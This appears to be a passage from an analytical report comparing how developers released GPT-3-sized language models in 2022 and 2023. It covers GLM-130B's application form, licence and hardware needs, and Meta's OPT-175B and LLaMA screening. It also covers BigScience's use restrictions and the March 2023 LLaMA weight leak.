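The case for GLM-130B is strongest in Chinese and on zero-shot tasks based on a passage in the prompt. Its advantage on such tasks came from its design as well as from training on similar tasks, since it also appears on LAMBADA, which was not among the 74 training datasets. On English tasks with worked examples, the evidence suggests that the two models were about equally good. This was also the developers' stated aim. The conference abstract of *GLM-130B* describes an attempt to release a model "as good as GPT-3 (davinci)", using OpenAI's name for the original GPT-3 model. GPT-3 was probably better at recalling facts in English.

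Cottier's "probably better" is therefore a fair judgement of the average across these uses. A user who needed a model for only one kind of task could reasonably have preferred either.

### The versions of GPT-3 on sale in 2022

By 2022 few of OpenAI's customers still had a reason to use the original GPT-3, because text-davinci-002, the fine-tuned version that came first in HELM, cost the same. Liang and colleagues recorded what their tests cost at OpenAI's prices, which works out at two cents per thousand tokens for both versions.

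GLM-130B was far behind text-davinci-002, the newer version of GPT-3. In HELM, text-davinci-002 won more than 90% of its accuracy comparisons with other models. It scored 62% on a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where no other model reached 37%. It also got 35% of school mathematics problems right, and the only other model above 16% was one OpenAI had specialised for computer code. GLM-130B beat it on some tests, including the film reviews, but the gap between them was much larger than any between GLM-130B and the original GPT-3.

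Zhipu drew a similar conclusion about its own model. Zhang's presentation notes, for example, that neither GPT-3 nor GLM-130B gives a satisfying answer when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, unless the user words the prompt carefully. The company later built ChatGLM, a chatbot, by fine-tuning GLM-130B on instructions and human preferences.

All these scores were soon outdated. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Lite*, a smaller set of tests published in December 2023, covered models from 11 developers but did not include GLM-130B, OPT-175B, BLOOM or the original GPT-3.

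## How could one obtain GLM-130B, and why was there a form?

To get GLM-130B's weights, people filled in an online form and accepted a licence for non-commercial research. One applicant was downloading the weights within minutes, so any check was probably light, and finding suitable hardware was a bigger obstacle for most people. The developers gave no reason for the form in their announcement, and they argued against restricting access in their paper.

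### From the download link to a working copy

Zeng and colleagues announced GLM-130B on 4 August 2022, two months before their paper came out. They put the code on GitHub. The instructions there include two download links for the weights, and both lead to the same Google form. They don't include any information about who may apply, what would count against an applicant or how long a reply takes.

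An engineer in California requested the weights in January 2023 and described the process in Full Stack Deep Learning's *Vanilla GPT-3 quality from an open source model on a single machine*. After submitting the form, the engineer got a quick reply, accepted the licence and began downloading within minutes. The weights came as an archive of about 260 gigabytes, split into 60 parts. Downloading and unpacking them took at most two hours on a rented machine in a data centre. On a home connection of 50 megabits a second, the download alone would have taken more than 11 hours.

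The unpacked weights came in eight pieces, one for each processor in the standard setup, and users with a different setup had to run a conversion script. The engineer had more trouble with the supporting software, which included a largely outdated Nvidia library that users had to compile themselves.

A reply that fast suggests automatic approval or a very brief check. One case is not enough to establish how the team handled requests in general, because it may have treated applicants differently depending on their country, employer or stated purpose. Roughly a thousand organisations applied in the first year, or about three a day, so a small team could have read the forms instead of approving requests automatically.

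People could also try GLM-130B without the weights, so a rejected applicant would still have had hosted access. The team ran a public demonstration on Hugging Face, and Zeng and colleagues mention a free API for individual users.

The repository now belongs to Z.ai's GitHub account and still has Zeng and colleagues' download links. As of March 2025, nobody had updated the code since July 2023, and it is unclear whether anyone still answers requests.

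### The two licences

The code has the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change, redistribute or sell the code if they keep the required notices. The weights have their own, much stricter licence, which ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License* reproduces in full. GitHub labels the whole repository "Apache 2.0", so a visitor who read only the label could easily have thought the weights were free for commercial use too.

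The licence for the weights is free and worldwide, but it covers only the user's own non-commercial research. It forbids commercial, military and illegal uses. Under the licence's text, the team can revoke it without having to show that the user broke the terms. The text doesn't require users to report on their work or to delete their copies after a revocation.

The licence is less clear on redistribution. It explicitly forbids distributing the weights for commercial, military or illegal purposes, but it has no explicit rule about a researcher giving a colleague a free copy. It requires every copy to carry the licence notice, which implies that some copying is allowed. But it grants users only a right to "use" the weights, and they cannot transfer or sublicense that right, so the colleague would have a copy but no permission to use it. The safest reading is that everyone had to apply separately.

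Users also agree not to do anything that "may undermine China's national security and national unity", harm the public interest or infringe people's rights. Full Stack Deep Learning's engineer found most of the restrictions fairly standard but called the one about China "eyebrow-raising". The licence does not define the terms used in these restrictions, so a political scientist who tested what the model writes about Taiwan, for example, could not be sure whether publishing the results would breach it.

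Chinese law governs the licence, and any dispute goes to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing. The licensor is the "GLM-130B Model Team", not Tsinghua University or Zhipu.AI, which leaves some doubt about who would bring or answer a case. These terms did not slow the download, but they may have deterred institutions that had lawyers review the licence.

### Was GLM-130B open to anyone?

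The developers described the model as more open than the licence suggests. Tsinghua University's Knowledge Engineering Group (KEG), which led the project, wrote in the announcement that the goal was a model that "anyone, anywhere can download". It also called the weights "publicly available", and the Chinese project page by Zeng and colleagues has a similar phrase.

Zeng and colleagues are more careful in the paper's abstract, where they call the weights "publicly accessible" and use "open-sourced" only for the code, training logs and other material. Later in the paper, they include the weights in what they list as open-sourced. They also call OPT-175B an open-source effort, although they had applied to Meta for it and waited months without approval. By their usage, a model could be open source even if people had to apply for it and might not get it.

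Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is inconsistent about whether GLM-130B required approval. Formally, the model did require it, because applicants had to fill in a form and accept terms that prohibited commercial use. GLM-130B therefore did not meet Cottier's condition that anyone be able to download a model immediately.

If the engineer's experience was typical, though, Cottier's other description, that anyone could download the weights, is nearly true in practice. A company wanting to sell a product based on GLM-130B could not honestly accept the licence, but the form would have done little to stop someone willing to lie. On this point, Cottier's 90% claim depends on a few minutes' delay and a promise about use.

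### Who requested the weights

By August 2023, about 1,000 organisations in 69 countries had requested GLM-130B, according to Zhang's presentation for Zhipu. Slides from Tsinghua KEG give the same number of countries and "1000+" organisations. Zhang names 42 of them. Fourteen are Western companies and universities, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook, Stanford and MIT. The other 28 are Chinese, including three universities in Hong Kong. Several of the 42, such as Baidu, Huawei and Google, had their own large language models.

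These figures count requests, not approvals, and don't show how many applicants downloaded the weights or managed to run them. Google or Stanford may be on the list because a single employee or student applied. At Stanford, though, Liang and colleagues did test the model.

Most of the organisations seem to have applied in the first eight months. In slides from May 2023, Yuxiao Dong of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group already counted more than 1,000 research institutions in 60 countries between August 2022 and March 2023. Both totals are round numbers, so there may have been some growth between them, but demand had probably slowed. One likely reason is that in March 2023 the team released ChatGLM-6B, a much smaller chatbot that anyone could download, and it had five million downloads by August. We can't tell from this comparison how many people the form deterred, because ChatGLM-6B was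 also newer, easier to talk to and small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

### The hardware needed to run it

Large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. For reasonable speed, all the weights have to fit in the GPUs' own memory. Zeng and colleagues stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes:

130 billion weights × 2 bytes = 260 gigabytes

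The model also needs memory for its intermediate calculations. Full Stack Deep Learning estimates that this adds about a quarter, for a total of around 320 gigabytes. The largest GPUs then in general use had 80 gigabytes, so GLM-130B needed several working together.

Zeng and colleagues chose GLM-130B's size so that it could run on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100 GPUs, which have 320 gigabytes of memory in total. They used GPT-3's layer width and calculated that the model could have at most 130 billion parameters. A model with 175 billion parameters needs 350 gigabytes for its weights alone, so OPT-175B and BLOOM required servers with the more expensive 80-gigabyte A100s.

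A server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s still cost far more than most people could afford, about $200,000 according to Full Stack Deep Learning. The engineer rented one for $8.80 an hour, less than a third of Amazon's price, but could not find one with permanent storage. Giving up the machine would therefore have meant downloading the weights again.

Renting was also expensive for the amount of text the model produced. GLM-130B took about five seconds to process 100 tokens, which cost about 1.2 cents in rental fees. That was about six times the 0.2 cents OpenAI charged for 100 tokens from its most expensive model, whose results the engineer preferred.

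Cottier's estimates for Rethink Priorities seem to contradict this. Cottier calculated that someone could run BLOOM for 24 hours for $240 and produce 150 million words, which would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API. The daily cost is close to what the engineer paid, but 150 million words a day is about 1,700 a second, roughly a hundred times the engineer's rate. A machine can approach such speeds only if it works on many texts at once.

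OpenAI's API was cheaper for people who sent occasional requests, while renting a server to run GLM-130B could be cheaper for those who kept it constantly busy. Many users with that much work would have been businesses, which the model's licence excluded.

### Fitting the model on cheaper GPUs

On 24 August 2022, Zeng and colleagues published a way to run GLM-130B on much cheaper hardware by quantizing it, so that each weight took eight or four bits instead of 16. The table lists the setups they recommended.

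| GPUs | Total memory | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × A100 (40 GB) | 320 GB | 16 |
| 8 × V100 (32 GB) | 256 GB | 16, with some weights held outside the GPUs |
| 8 × V100 (32 GB) | 256 GB | 8 |
| 8 × RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 192 GB | 8 |
| 4 × RTX 3090 (24 GB) | 96 GB | 4 |
| 8 × RTX 2080 Ti (11 GB) | 88 GB | 4 |

The A100 and V100 are data-centre GPUs, while the RTX cards are consumer products bought mainly for games. At four bits (half a byte) each, 130 billion weights would need 65 gigabytes. The actual figure, according to Zeng and colleagues, is 70 gigabytes, partly because they did not compress every part of the model. Full Stack Deep Learning puts the total at 88 gigabytes with working memory included. This fits on four RTX 3090s but is slightly too much for a single 80-gigabyte GPU, which ruled out most services that rent out one GPU at a time and charge only for the seconds used.

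Quantization works by rounding. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the range of a group of weights into equal steps and stores the number of the nearest step. If the weights in a group lie between −0.7 and 0.7, the steps can be 0.1 apart. A weight of 0.34 then becomes step 3, which the program later reads as 0.3, a small error. But if one weight in the group were 7.0, the steps would have to be about 1.0 apart, and 0.34 would become zero. The method therefore works best when a group has no unusually large weights.

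Zeng and colleagues found that GLM-130B's weights were more tightly clustered than those of similar models. When they compressed it to four bits, its score on LAMBADA fell from 80.2% to 79.5%, its score on MMLU stayed at 44.8%, and its predictions on the Pile became about 1% worse. The compressed model scored better than uncompressed GPT-3 on all three tests. BLOOM stopped working well when compressed to four bits, which Zeng and colleagues attributed to a wider spread of weights in two kinds of layer.

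GLM-130B's developers compressed only the model's weights. They kept the intermediate results at 16 bits because, by their count, about 30% were extreme values. The program also converts each weight back to 16 bits before using it, so compression saves memory but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Four RTX 3090s took 8.2 seconds to generate 128 tokens with the compressed model, compared with 4.3 seconds for eight A100s.

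Three short tests cannot rule out losses on other tasks, but they are good evidence that the compressed model still performed about as well as GPT-3. A university department or a determined hobbyist could build a machine with four gaming cards, while few could have bought a $200,000 server. For most individuals, though, building even that machine was harder than filling out a form that took minutes.

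### Why the team used a form

The team's ethics statement counts against the obvious explanation for the form, that it was meant to prevent misuse. Zeng and colleagues accept that people could use GLM-130B for telephone fraud, political propaganda and harassment, but argue that wide access is a better defence than restriction. They reason that only governments and large companies can afford to train such models, with no guarantee that they will use them well. Without access, outsiders may not realise that a language model played a part in some harm. Researchers who have the weights can study the model's internal calculations, look for bias and falsehoods, and develop ways to detect machine-written text.

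The need for research into defences is a good argument against keeping a model entirely private, but a weaker one for letting anyone download it, because a researcher working on detection can fill in a form. Research also takes time to produce useful defences, while a fraudster can use the model immediately. But a form that gave people the weights within minutes would hardly have stopped a fraudster. The licence shows that the team cared about misuse, but it is only weak evidence that they used a form for that reason.

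The evidence for a commercial motive is better, at least for the licence. Tsinghua KEG recalled that at first no organisation was willing to sponsor such a large project and then give the result away. In April 2022, Zhipu.AI agreed to sponsor the computing, and the team trained the model on 96 of the company's eight-GPU servers. Zhipu.AI also sent staff to help test the model and build the demonstration website. Three of the researchers, including both lead authors, did part of the work as interns at the company.

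Dong's slides instead credit a supercomputing centre in Jinan with the computing for GLM-130B, and Zhipu only with the computing for ChatGLM. Both accounts could be true if Zhipu paid for machines at the centre. Either way, the company had a large stake in the project.

By August 2023, Zhipu was also selling access to three versions of ChatGLM through an API. In slides from the same year, Tsinghua KEG described the 130-billion-parameter version as "not open-sourced, but available through API". GLM-130B's terms barred commercial use, so competitors could not legally sell the model on which this product was based. Zhipu later used a form for a similar purpose. Its licence for GLM-4-9B let academics use the weights for free but told commercial users to register online.

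These facts are documented, but it is an inference that Zhipu had such plans in mind when the team set up the form in 2022. The facts also explain the licence better than they explain the form. BigScience attached conditions to BLOOM and still let anyone download it, and the GLM-130B team could have done the same.

Chinese regulation may also explain the form. The licence's wording on national security and unity shows that the team was considering political risk, and a list of recipients might have helped if officials had asked who had the model. But neither the announcement nor the ethics statement mentions a legal requirement. China's rules on generative AI services took effect only in August 2023, a year after the release, so they could not have required the form.

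The best clue to why there was a form is that the team counted the requests and showed the totals and the best-known names in presentations. In the announcement, Tsinghua KEG appealed for sponsors to help train GLM-130B on about four trillion tokens, ten times as many as it had used. Interest from Google and Stanford would have strengthened that appeal. Contact details also gave the team a way to reach users if it changed the licence, which the text warns might happen.

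The developers did not explain the form, but they most likely wanted a record of who had the weights and each user's explicit agreement to the non-commercial terms. They could get both while approving nearly everyone. They may also have copied Meta, which had started taking applications for OPT-175B three months earlier.

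## How did other developers in China and the West control access, and why?

Most developers of models around GPT-3's size kept the weights private and either offered a hosted service or published only a paper. Meta sent OPT-175B to researchers who passed a manual check, while BigScience, Yandex and the research collective EleutherAI let anyone download their models. Companies in China and the West mostly made the same choices, and whether a company or a research group led a project explains the differences in access better than the project's country does.

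### Who could get OPT-175B

Meta announced OPT-175B on 3 May 2022 as the largest in a family of models. Cottier knew of no earlier GPT-3-like model whose weights outsiders could get. Anyone could immediately download the smaller versions, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Meta added a 66-billion-parameter version within three weeks, according to The Decoder's *Meta releases largest open source AI language model to date* (2022).

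Meta AI required people to apply for access to the 175-billion-parameter version of OPT. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) lists the eligible groups as academic researchers, people in government and civil society organisations, and industry research laboratories. Meta asked applicants for their affiliation, intended use and previous related publications.

Meta seems to have checked applicants much more carefully than the GLM-130B team did. Staff compared the details on each form before sending a download link. They gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, used a university or research-laboratory email address and described their plans at length. Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022) reports that by 26 July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had applied, and Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries,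 including about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories.

That is about one approval for every seven requests. The actual approval rate may have been higher, because several people at one university could apply separately but count as one entity. Meta was also still widening access, so it may have approved some of the other applicants later.

Cottier estimated that about 1,000 people were eligible for OPT-175B, with a 90% range of 200 to 3,000. He based this on the number of language researchers at top universities and thought Meta could approve all of them within a year. His estimate of 1,000 seems too low. Meta reported approving 668 entities in the first twelve weeks, and if each had just two qualified researchers, the total would already have passed 1,300.

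### Meta's terms and reasons

Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) allows only non-commercial research. It prohibits military and nuclear work, surveillance, biometric processing, and access from countries under a US embargo. The surveillance ban covers "any research or development relating to surveillance", which, read literally, could include a study of how to protect people from it. The limits also apply to the model's output, so a recipient may not sell it. Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice.

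These terms are about as strict as GLM-130B's and similarly unclear about redistribution. Recipients may "distribute" the model for non-commercial research, but the licence is personal and they cannot sublicense it. A researcher who posted the weights online for other researchers could have argued that the text allowed it.

Meta released all the OPT models under the same licence but required the form only for the largest. The Decoder repeated Meta's description of the 66-billion-parameter version as accessible without restrictions, which was true of downloading it but not of using it commercially.

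Meta AI said it chose a non-commercial licence for OPT-175B "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) adds that the technology was "premature for commercial deployment" and that researchers should measure its limitations before companies built products on it. The researchers' own tests supported this caution: OPT-175B produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 or PaLM, even after fairly harmless prompts. They had used none of the known methods for reducing toxicity, because they wanted to replicate GPT-3.

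These are good reasons to discourage commercial use, but they don't explain why Meta required an access form for only one model. Meta trained the smaller models on the same text, including a large collection of unmoderated Reddit discussions, so they probably had similar faults. Meta may have thought that a more capable model was more dangerous, but neither the paper nor the announcement makes that argument.

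The licence also left Meta free to use the model commercially. Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's AI research laboratories, acknowledged in IEEE Spectrum's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI* (2022) that there was a lot of interest in this inside the company. The same licence served both commercial and safety purposes, though this doesn't show that the safety reasons were insincere.

Connor Leahy, one of EleutherAI's founders, told IEEE Spectrum that a non-commercial release on request "falls short of truly open", but that Meta's publication of its training logbook was unprecedented, as far as he knew. Anyone could download the code and read the logbook, a daily record of a training run in which hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. Sameer Singh, a language-model researcher quoted in UC Irvine's *Meta’s Challenge to OpenAI*, thought such records might be more useful to researchers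 than the model itself. Researchers whom Meta turned down therefore still had much more to work with than those who wanted to study PaLM or Gopher.

### The GLM-130B team's applications

The developers of GLM-130B applied to Meta for access to OPT-175B. In a footnote to their paper, Zeng and colleagues write that their applications "have not been approved for months". They do not say that Meta rejected the applications or give a reason for the delay.

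They were strong candidates under Meta's published criteria. They worked at a leading university, had published research on language models and had an obvious use for OPT-175B, since they were building a model of similar size. Stanford's HELM team, by contrast, could run OPT-175B for its tests. Two of its members, Percy Liang and Rishi Bommasani, had discussed responsible release with Meta's researchers, who thank them in the OPT paper. This isn't evidence of favouritism, because a Stanford laboratory would have met the criteria anyway.

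The episode shows how little an applicant could do about a delay. Meta published its priorities, while the GLM-130B team published none for its own form. But neither Meta's announcement nor its July update mentions a deadline for decisions, a duty to explain them or a way to appeal.

### BLOOM: restricting uses instead of users

BigScience released BLOOM on 12 July 2022 to "any individual or institution" that accepted its licence, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (2022). The participants, who came from more than 250 institutions in over 70 countries, wanted speakers of the model's 46 languages to be able to examine it wherever they lived or worked.

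BigScience had first considered a non-commercial licence, like Meta's. According to Jernite, Talat and colleagues (2022) in *Social Context of LLMs*, it abandoned the idea because participants found commercial use hard to define and decided that other features of a use often mattered more to the risk of harm. For example, a free website that gives bad medical advice can do more harm than a company that uses a model to sort its own documents.

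BigScience chose to prohibit particular uses of BLOOM. Its license (BigScience, 2022) grants users a permanent and irrevocable right to copy, change and redistribute the model. They may also run it as a service for others, but they must avoid thirteen kinds of use, including exploiting children, interpreting medical results and publishing text without a notice that a machine wrote it. Anyone who offers the model to others must hold them to the same rules.

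Prohibiting particular uses matches the stated concern about misuse more closely than banning profit does, but it is hard to enforce. BigScience had no list of approved recipients. It reserves the right in the licence to restrict prohibited uses "remotely or otherwise", but it cannot do so on someone else's computer. The rules mostly affect people who intend to obey them, such as companies with legal departments.

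BigScience could be generous with access because it had no product to protect. Two French public bodies, CNRS and GENCI, provided computing worth about €3 million. Hugging Face, which employed several of the people who wrote the licence, stood to gain from open releases because it hosts them.

### YaLM-100B and GPT-NeoX-20B

Yandex released YaLM-100B under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies could build products on it without accepting a list of prohibited uses like BLOOM's. Yandex said it did so because only large companies could afford to train such models, while researchers and developers everywhere needed access to them.

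EleutherAI had released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, also under a permissive licence. It was the most open of the nine models in Cottier's case studies, and the only one whose developer published the complete training data. EleutherAI said it released the model for research, particularly into AI safety and how models work internally. Its members, most of whom worked on the project part-time, believed this research required access to the weights.

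When GPT-NeoX-20B came out, EleutherAI knew of no larger dense text-predicting model with public weights. About three months later, Meta released a larger one, the 30-billion-parameter OPT. GPT-NeoX-20B was still more useful to some people because, unlike OPT, they could use it commercially.

### Developers that kept the weights

OpenAI's API was the model for several others. OpenAI limited how much its customers could use GPT-3 and reviewed their planned applications.

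AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, offered Jurassic-1 Jumbo through a similar service, with a free basic tier for anyone who signed up. It described the service as a way to democratise access to AI. In one sense it was, since a student with no publications could start using the model at once, though they probably could not have obtained OPT-175B. But AI21's business was selling access to its models, and releasing the weights would have let other companies sell the same service.

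According to Shevlane, AI21 had also once trained a model like GPT-2 and held it back to follow OpenAI's staged release schedule. The company did not think the risks justified a staged release, but said it followed the schedule out of "respect for our colleagues who have thought hard about these issues".

In China, the server maker Inspur gave outsiders access to Yuan 1.0 through an API, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. Zeng and colleagues place ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory, among the models that the public could not use at all or could reach only through limited APIs. Huawei and its partners released the versions of PanGu-alpha with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters but withheld the 200-billion-parameter version. A year later, Meta also restricted access by model size, although it was willing to send its largest model to approved researchers.

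Google released the weights of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, in 2019, but withheld those of PaLM and the conversational model LaMDA in 2022. Iulia Turc, a former software engineer at Google Research, told Cottier that "ethical concerns were the single most important reason". Turc acknowledged that this could sound like public relations, but believed that the managers involved were genuinely worried. Google was also reluctant to put such models in its internal products. This supports Turc's account, because a company protecting only its commercial advantage would have had less reason to hold back there. DeepMind also based its access decisions partly on the risk of misuse.

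### The motives compared

Developers cited the risk of misuse to justify nearly every kind of access decision. Google gave it as a reason to withhold PaLM, and Meta gave it as a reason to limit OPT-175B to research. BigScience responded with a list of prohibited uses, while the GLM-130B team argued that wide access was the better defence. Concern about misuse alone can't explain these differences. The developers disagreed about whether outsiders with the weights would do more to cause harm or to prevent it, and in 2022 none of them had much evidence because few models of this size had been released.

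**Commercial value** explains more. The Next Web's *Don’t expect large language models like the next GPT to be democratized* (2022) argues that large models are extremely expensive to train and give their owners an advantage worth protecting. A company that sells access to a model loses some of that advantage when it releases the weights.

The same reasoning can favour releasing other parts of a project. Nvidia published Megatron, its code for training large language models, but not the weights of the model it had trained with that code. Shevlane observes that people who use the code are likely to buy Nvidia's chips for the training. If they had the finished weights, they would not need to train the model themselves.

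Meta, BigScience, EleutherAI and the GLM-130B team all wanted outsiders to be able to study large models and check claims about them. Zhang and colleagues at Meta added an environmental reason. They estimated that training OPT-175B had emitted 75 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with 500 tonnes for GPT-3, and said that sharing the weights would spare other groups from repeating the work. Releasing weights through an application form can also serve these purposes, unless it excludes too many of the researchers who would use them.

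The four projects also presented their releases as a response to other developers' secrecy. BigScience wanted "to change this status quo", in which a few companies controlled the technology. Meta's researchers complained that restricted access had held back work on bias and toxicity. Zeng and colleagues wrote that closed models were severely holding back the field's development. Cottier calls this a reactive push for openness, and it helps explain why OPT-175B has the same number of parameters as GPT-3.

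Access by application and a non-commercial licence suit a developer that wants researchers to use its model but may want to make money from it later. Meta and the GLM-130B team were both in this position, and the team's sponsor later sold a chatbot based on the model. Yandex doesn't fit this explanation well. Like Google and Baidu, it had a large business in which language models were useful, yet it gave YaLM-100B away.

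### Country or type of developer?

If nationality explained these decisions, Chinese and Western developers would probably have released weights at clearly different rates. The table covers the fourteen large models compared earlier, plus GPT-NeoX-20B. "Company-led" includes partnerships in which a company had the main role.

| Developer | Models | Weights kept | Weights on application | Downloadable |
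|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| American or western European | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Israeli, Korean or Russian | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Company-led | 12 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Led by a university or research collective | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Chinese developers withheld the weights of three of their four models, and Western developers withheld five of eight. If Chinese developers had withheld one fewer, their rate would have been lower than the Western one. The difference by type of developer was larger, as companies withheld the weights of ten of their twelve models, while universities and research collectives withheld none of their three.

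That difference is unlikely to be chance. Five of the fifteen models had weights that outsiders could get. If developers had made those releases at random, the probability that all three research-led models would be among the five is:

(5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13) ≈ 0.022, or about 2%

This figure overstates the strength of the evidence. Google and DeepMind have the same owner and account for three of the fifteen models, so the decisions were not all independent. GLM-130B is also hard to classify, because Tsinghua University led the project but Zhipu.AI sponsored the computing. If it counts as a company's model, the probability rises to nearly 10%. The numbers suggest that access depended more on the type of developer than on the country, but there are too few models to be sure.

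The type of developer probably influenced access because it affects who pays and what they expect in return. BigScience's public funders, for example, had no competing product. But public involvement was not enough to make a model open. The state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory was involved in ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but outsiders could not get the model's weights.

Two Western research collectives let the public download a model of this size, but no Chinese developer in the table did. With only four Chinese models, this difference could easily be chance, and the one research-led project among them had a commercial sponsor. Nationality had a clearer effect on the legal terms. Meta's licence follows US embargoes and assigns disputes to California courts, while GLM-130B's refers to China's national security and assigns them to a Beijing court.

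### Should developers screen applicants?

The best argument for screening is that a developer cannot take weights back, so it should find out who is asking before it sends them. BigScience's licence gives it grounds to act after someone has broken the rules, whereas Meta's application form could stop that person from getting the model, at least if the application was careless or the affiliation was false. The form also let Meta start with a few hundred institutions and widen access as it learned from them. Recipients who sign an agreement under their own names also risk their jobs and reputations if they break it, unlike anonymous downloaders.

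Developers still use this reasoning for sensitive abilities. OpenAI's *Trusted access for life sciences* requires applicants to its biology programme to have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and authority to apply for their organisation. These requirements are meant to distinguish well-run laboratories from people with no legitimate scientific need. Unlike Meta, OpenAI can cut off a user it was wrong to approve.

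The main objection is that screening favours people who are already well connected. Publications and a university email address are evidence of standing in a field, not of trustworthiness. An independent researcher, a journalist or a small company without a research laboratory might have had an excellent reason to examine OPT-175B and still have been given low priority. This was an odd result for Meta, which hoped that the release would "increase the diversity of voices" in debates about the ethics of language models. Jernite and colleagues similarly wanted BLOOM to reach people outside the project, who might notice things that its developers had missed.

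One reply is that few of the people the form excluded could have run the model anyway. Cottier found a suitable server for $10 an hour, but only with a three-month commitment, or about $22,000 in total. Institutions can afford this more easily than individuals can. The cost makes the form less unfair than it looks, but it doesn't justify using affiliation as a test, since it would have kept out most people without money even without the form. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, later set up an API that let people use OPT-175B without the weights or a server.

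A developer could answer much of the objection by setting a deadline for decisions, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the company hear appeals, but it would need staff to do this. Meta received more than 50 requests a day in the first twelve weeks, and checking that many carefully is expensive for a model that brings in no revenue.

By mid-July 2022, the form also did little to prevent misuse. Someone Meta had turned away could download BLOOM, YaLM-100B or Meta's own 66-billion-parameter model, and any of these would have worked about as well for producing spam or propaganda. Researchers who needed OPT-175B itself, as Zeng and colleagues did for their comparison, could not use these models instead.

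## How long did the restrictions hold?

Meta's restrictions on LLaMA, the successor to OPT-175B, held for one week in 2023. That year, people also posted copies of OPT-175B and GLM-130B on Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether they had permission. By late May 2023, anyone could lawfully download a model that was very probably better than GPT-3, so screening applicants for models of that level had little purpose left.

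### The chance that someone leaks a copy

Every approved applicant receives a complete copy of the weights, so a single leak is enough to make the model public. Suppose that each of N holders has the same small chance p of leaking, and that no holder's behaviour affects anyone else's. One holder keeps the file private with probability 1 − p, and all of them do so with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore:

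1 − (1 − p)^N

The table shows the result if p is 0.1%, or one in a thousand.

| Holders | Chance of at least one leak |
|---|---|
| 200 | 18% |
| 668 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

The second row is the number of organisations that Meta AI had approved for OPT-175B after twelve weeks, and the third is roughly the number that requested GLM-130B. A developer uses an application form to get the model to many researchers, but a leak becomes more likely as more of them receive it.

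The 0.1% is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. The same factors affect every holder's decision, such as how many people want the model and whether an ordinary computer can run it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is worth leaking, in which case each holder has a 0.2% chance of leaking it, and that otherwise nobody does. The average risk per holder is still 0.1%, but with 1,000 holders the chance of a leak falls from 63% to 43%. On the other hand, a "holder" may be a laboratory where dozens of people can reach the file, which raises the risk per holder.

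Making each copy traceable would lower p, the chance that any one holder leaks the weights. A developer could change a few weights in each copy by amounts too small to affect the output, and record who received which version. A leaker would then risk being sued or fired. If this cut p to 0.01%, the chance of a leak would be 10% with 1,000 holders and 26% with 3,000. But tracing only deters people who know about it, and it wouldn't stop a thief who breaks into a holder's computer. A careful leaker might also erase the mark by quantizing the weights, which rounds every number.

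### Meta releases LLaMA

In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described four models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They trained small models on far more text than was usual for their size, because a small model takes less computation to run once trained. By the formula used earlier, the 13-billion-parameter model took about 7.8 × 10²² operations to train, a quarter of GPT-3's total. The largest took 5.5 × 10²³, about 1.7 times GPT-3's total.

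The table gives some of their results, with no worked examples in the prompt. All the figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | GPT-3 | LLaMA-13B | LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 60.5 | 78.1 | 85.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 81.0 | 80.1 | 82.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 79.2 | 84.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 57.6 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
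| RACE-high (reading comprehension) | 45.5 | 47.2 | 51.6 |
| Natural Questions (recalling facts) | 14.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |

LLaMA-65B beat GPT-3 on all seven common-sense tests for which both had scores. It also beat GPT-3 on reading comprehension and factual recall, where GLM-130B had been weaker than GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests and could run on a single data-centre GPU. Touvron and colleagues took the rival models' scores from earlier papers, so small differences mean little, but LLaMA-65B's lead was wide and consistent. It met the condition of being "uncontroversially better", which GLM-130B had probably not met.

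In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA's weights for non-commercial research and said it would decide on applications case by case. The eligible groups and the stated aim of preventing misuse were the same as for OPT-175B, but Meta now required an application even for the smallest model.

### The leak

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, someone also asked Meta to add the torrent to its own GitHub page.

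Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posted an interview transcript as shawwn (2023), found that the leaker had accidentally left a personal download link among the files. The link still worked, so Presser could download the models from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and told others how. Meta disabled the link within two hours. Presser then spent 90 minutes copying the models to a hosting service that didn't charge for downloads, and assumed that thousands of people got them that way.

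Presser thought Meta had created a separate link for each recipient and could identify the leaker from its records. If so, someone leaked a traceable copy, perhaps without knowing it could be traced.

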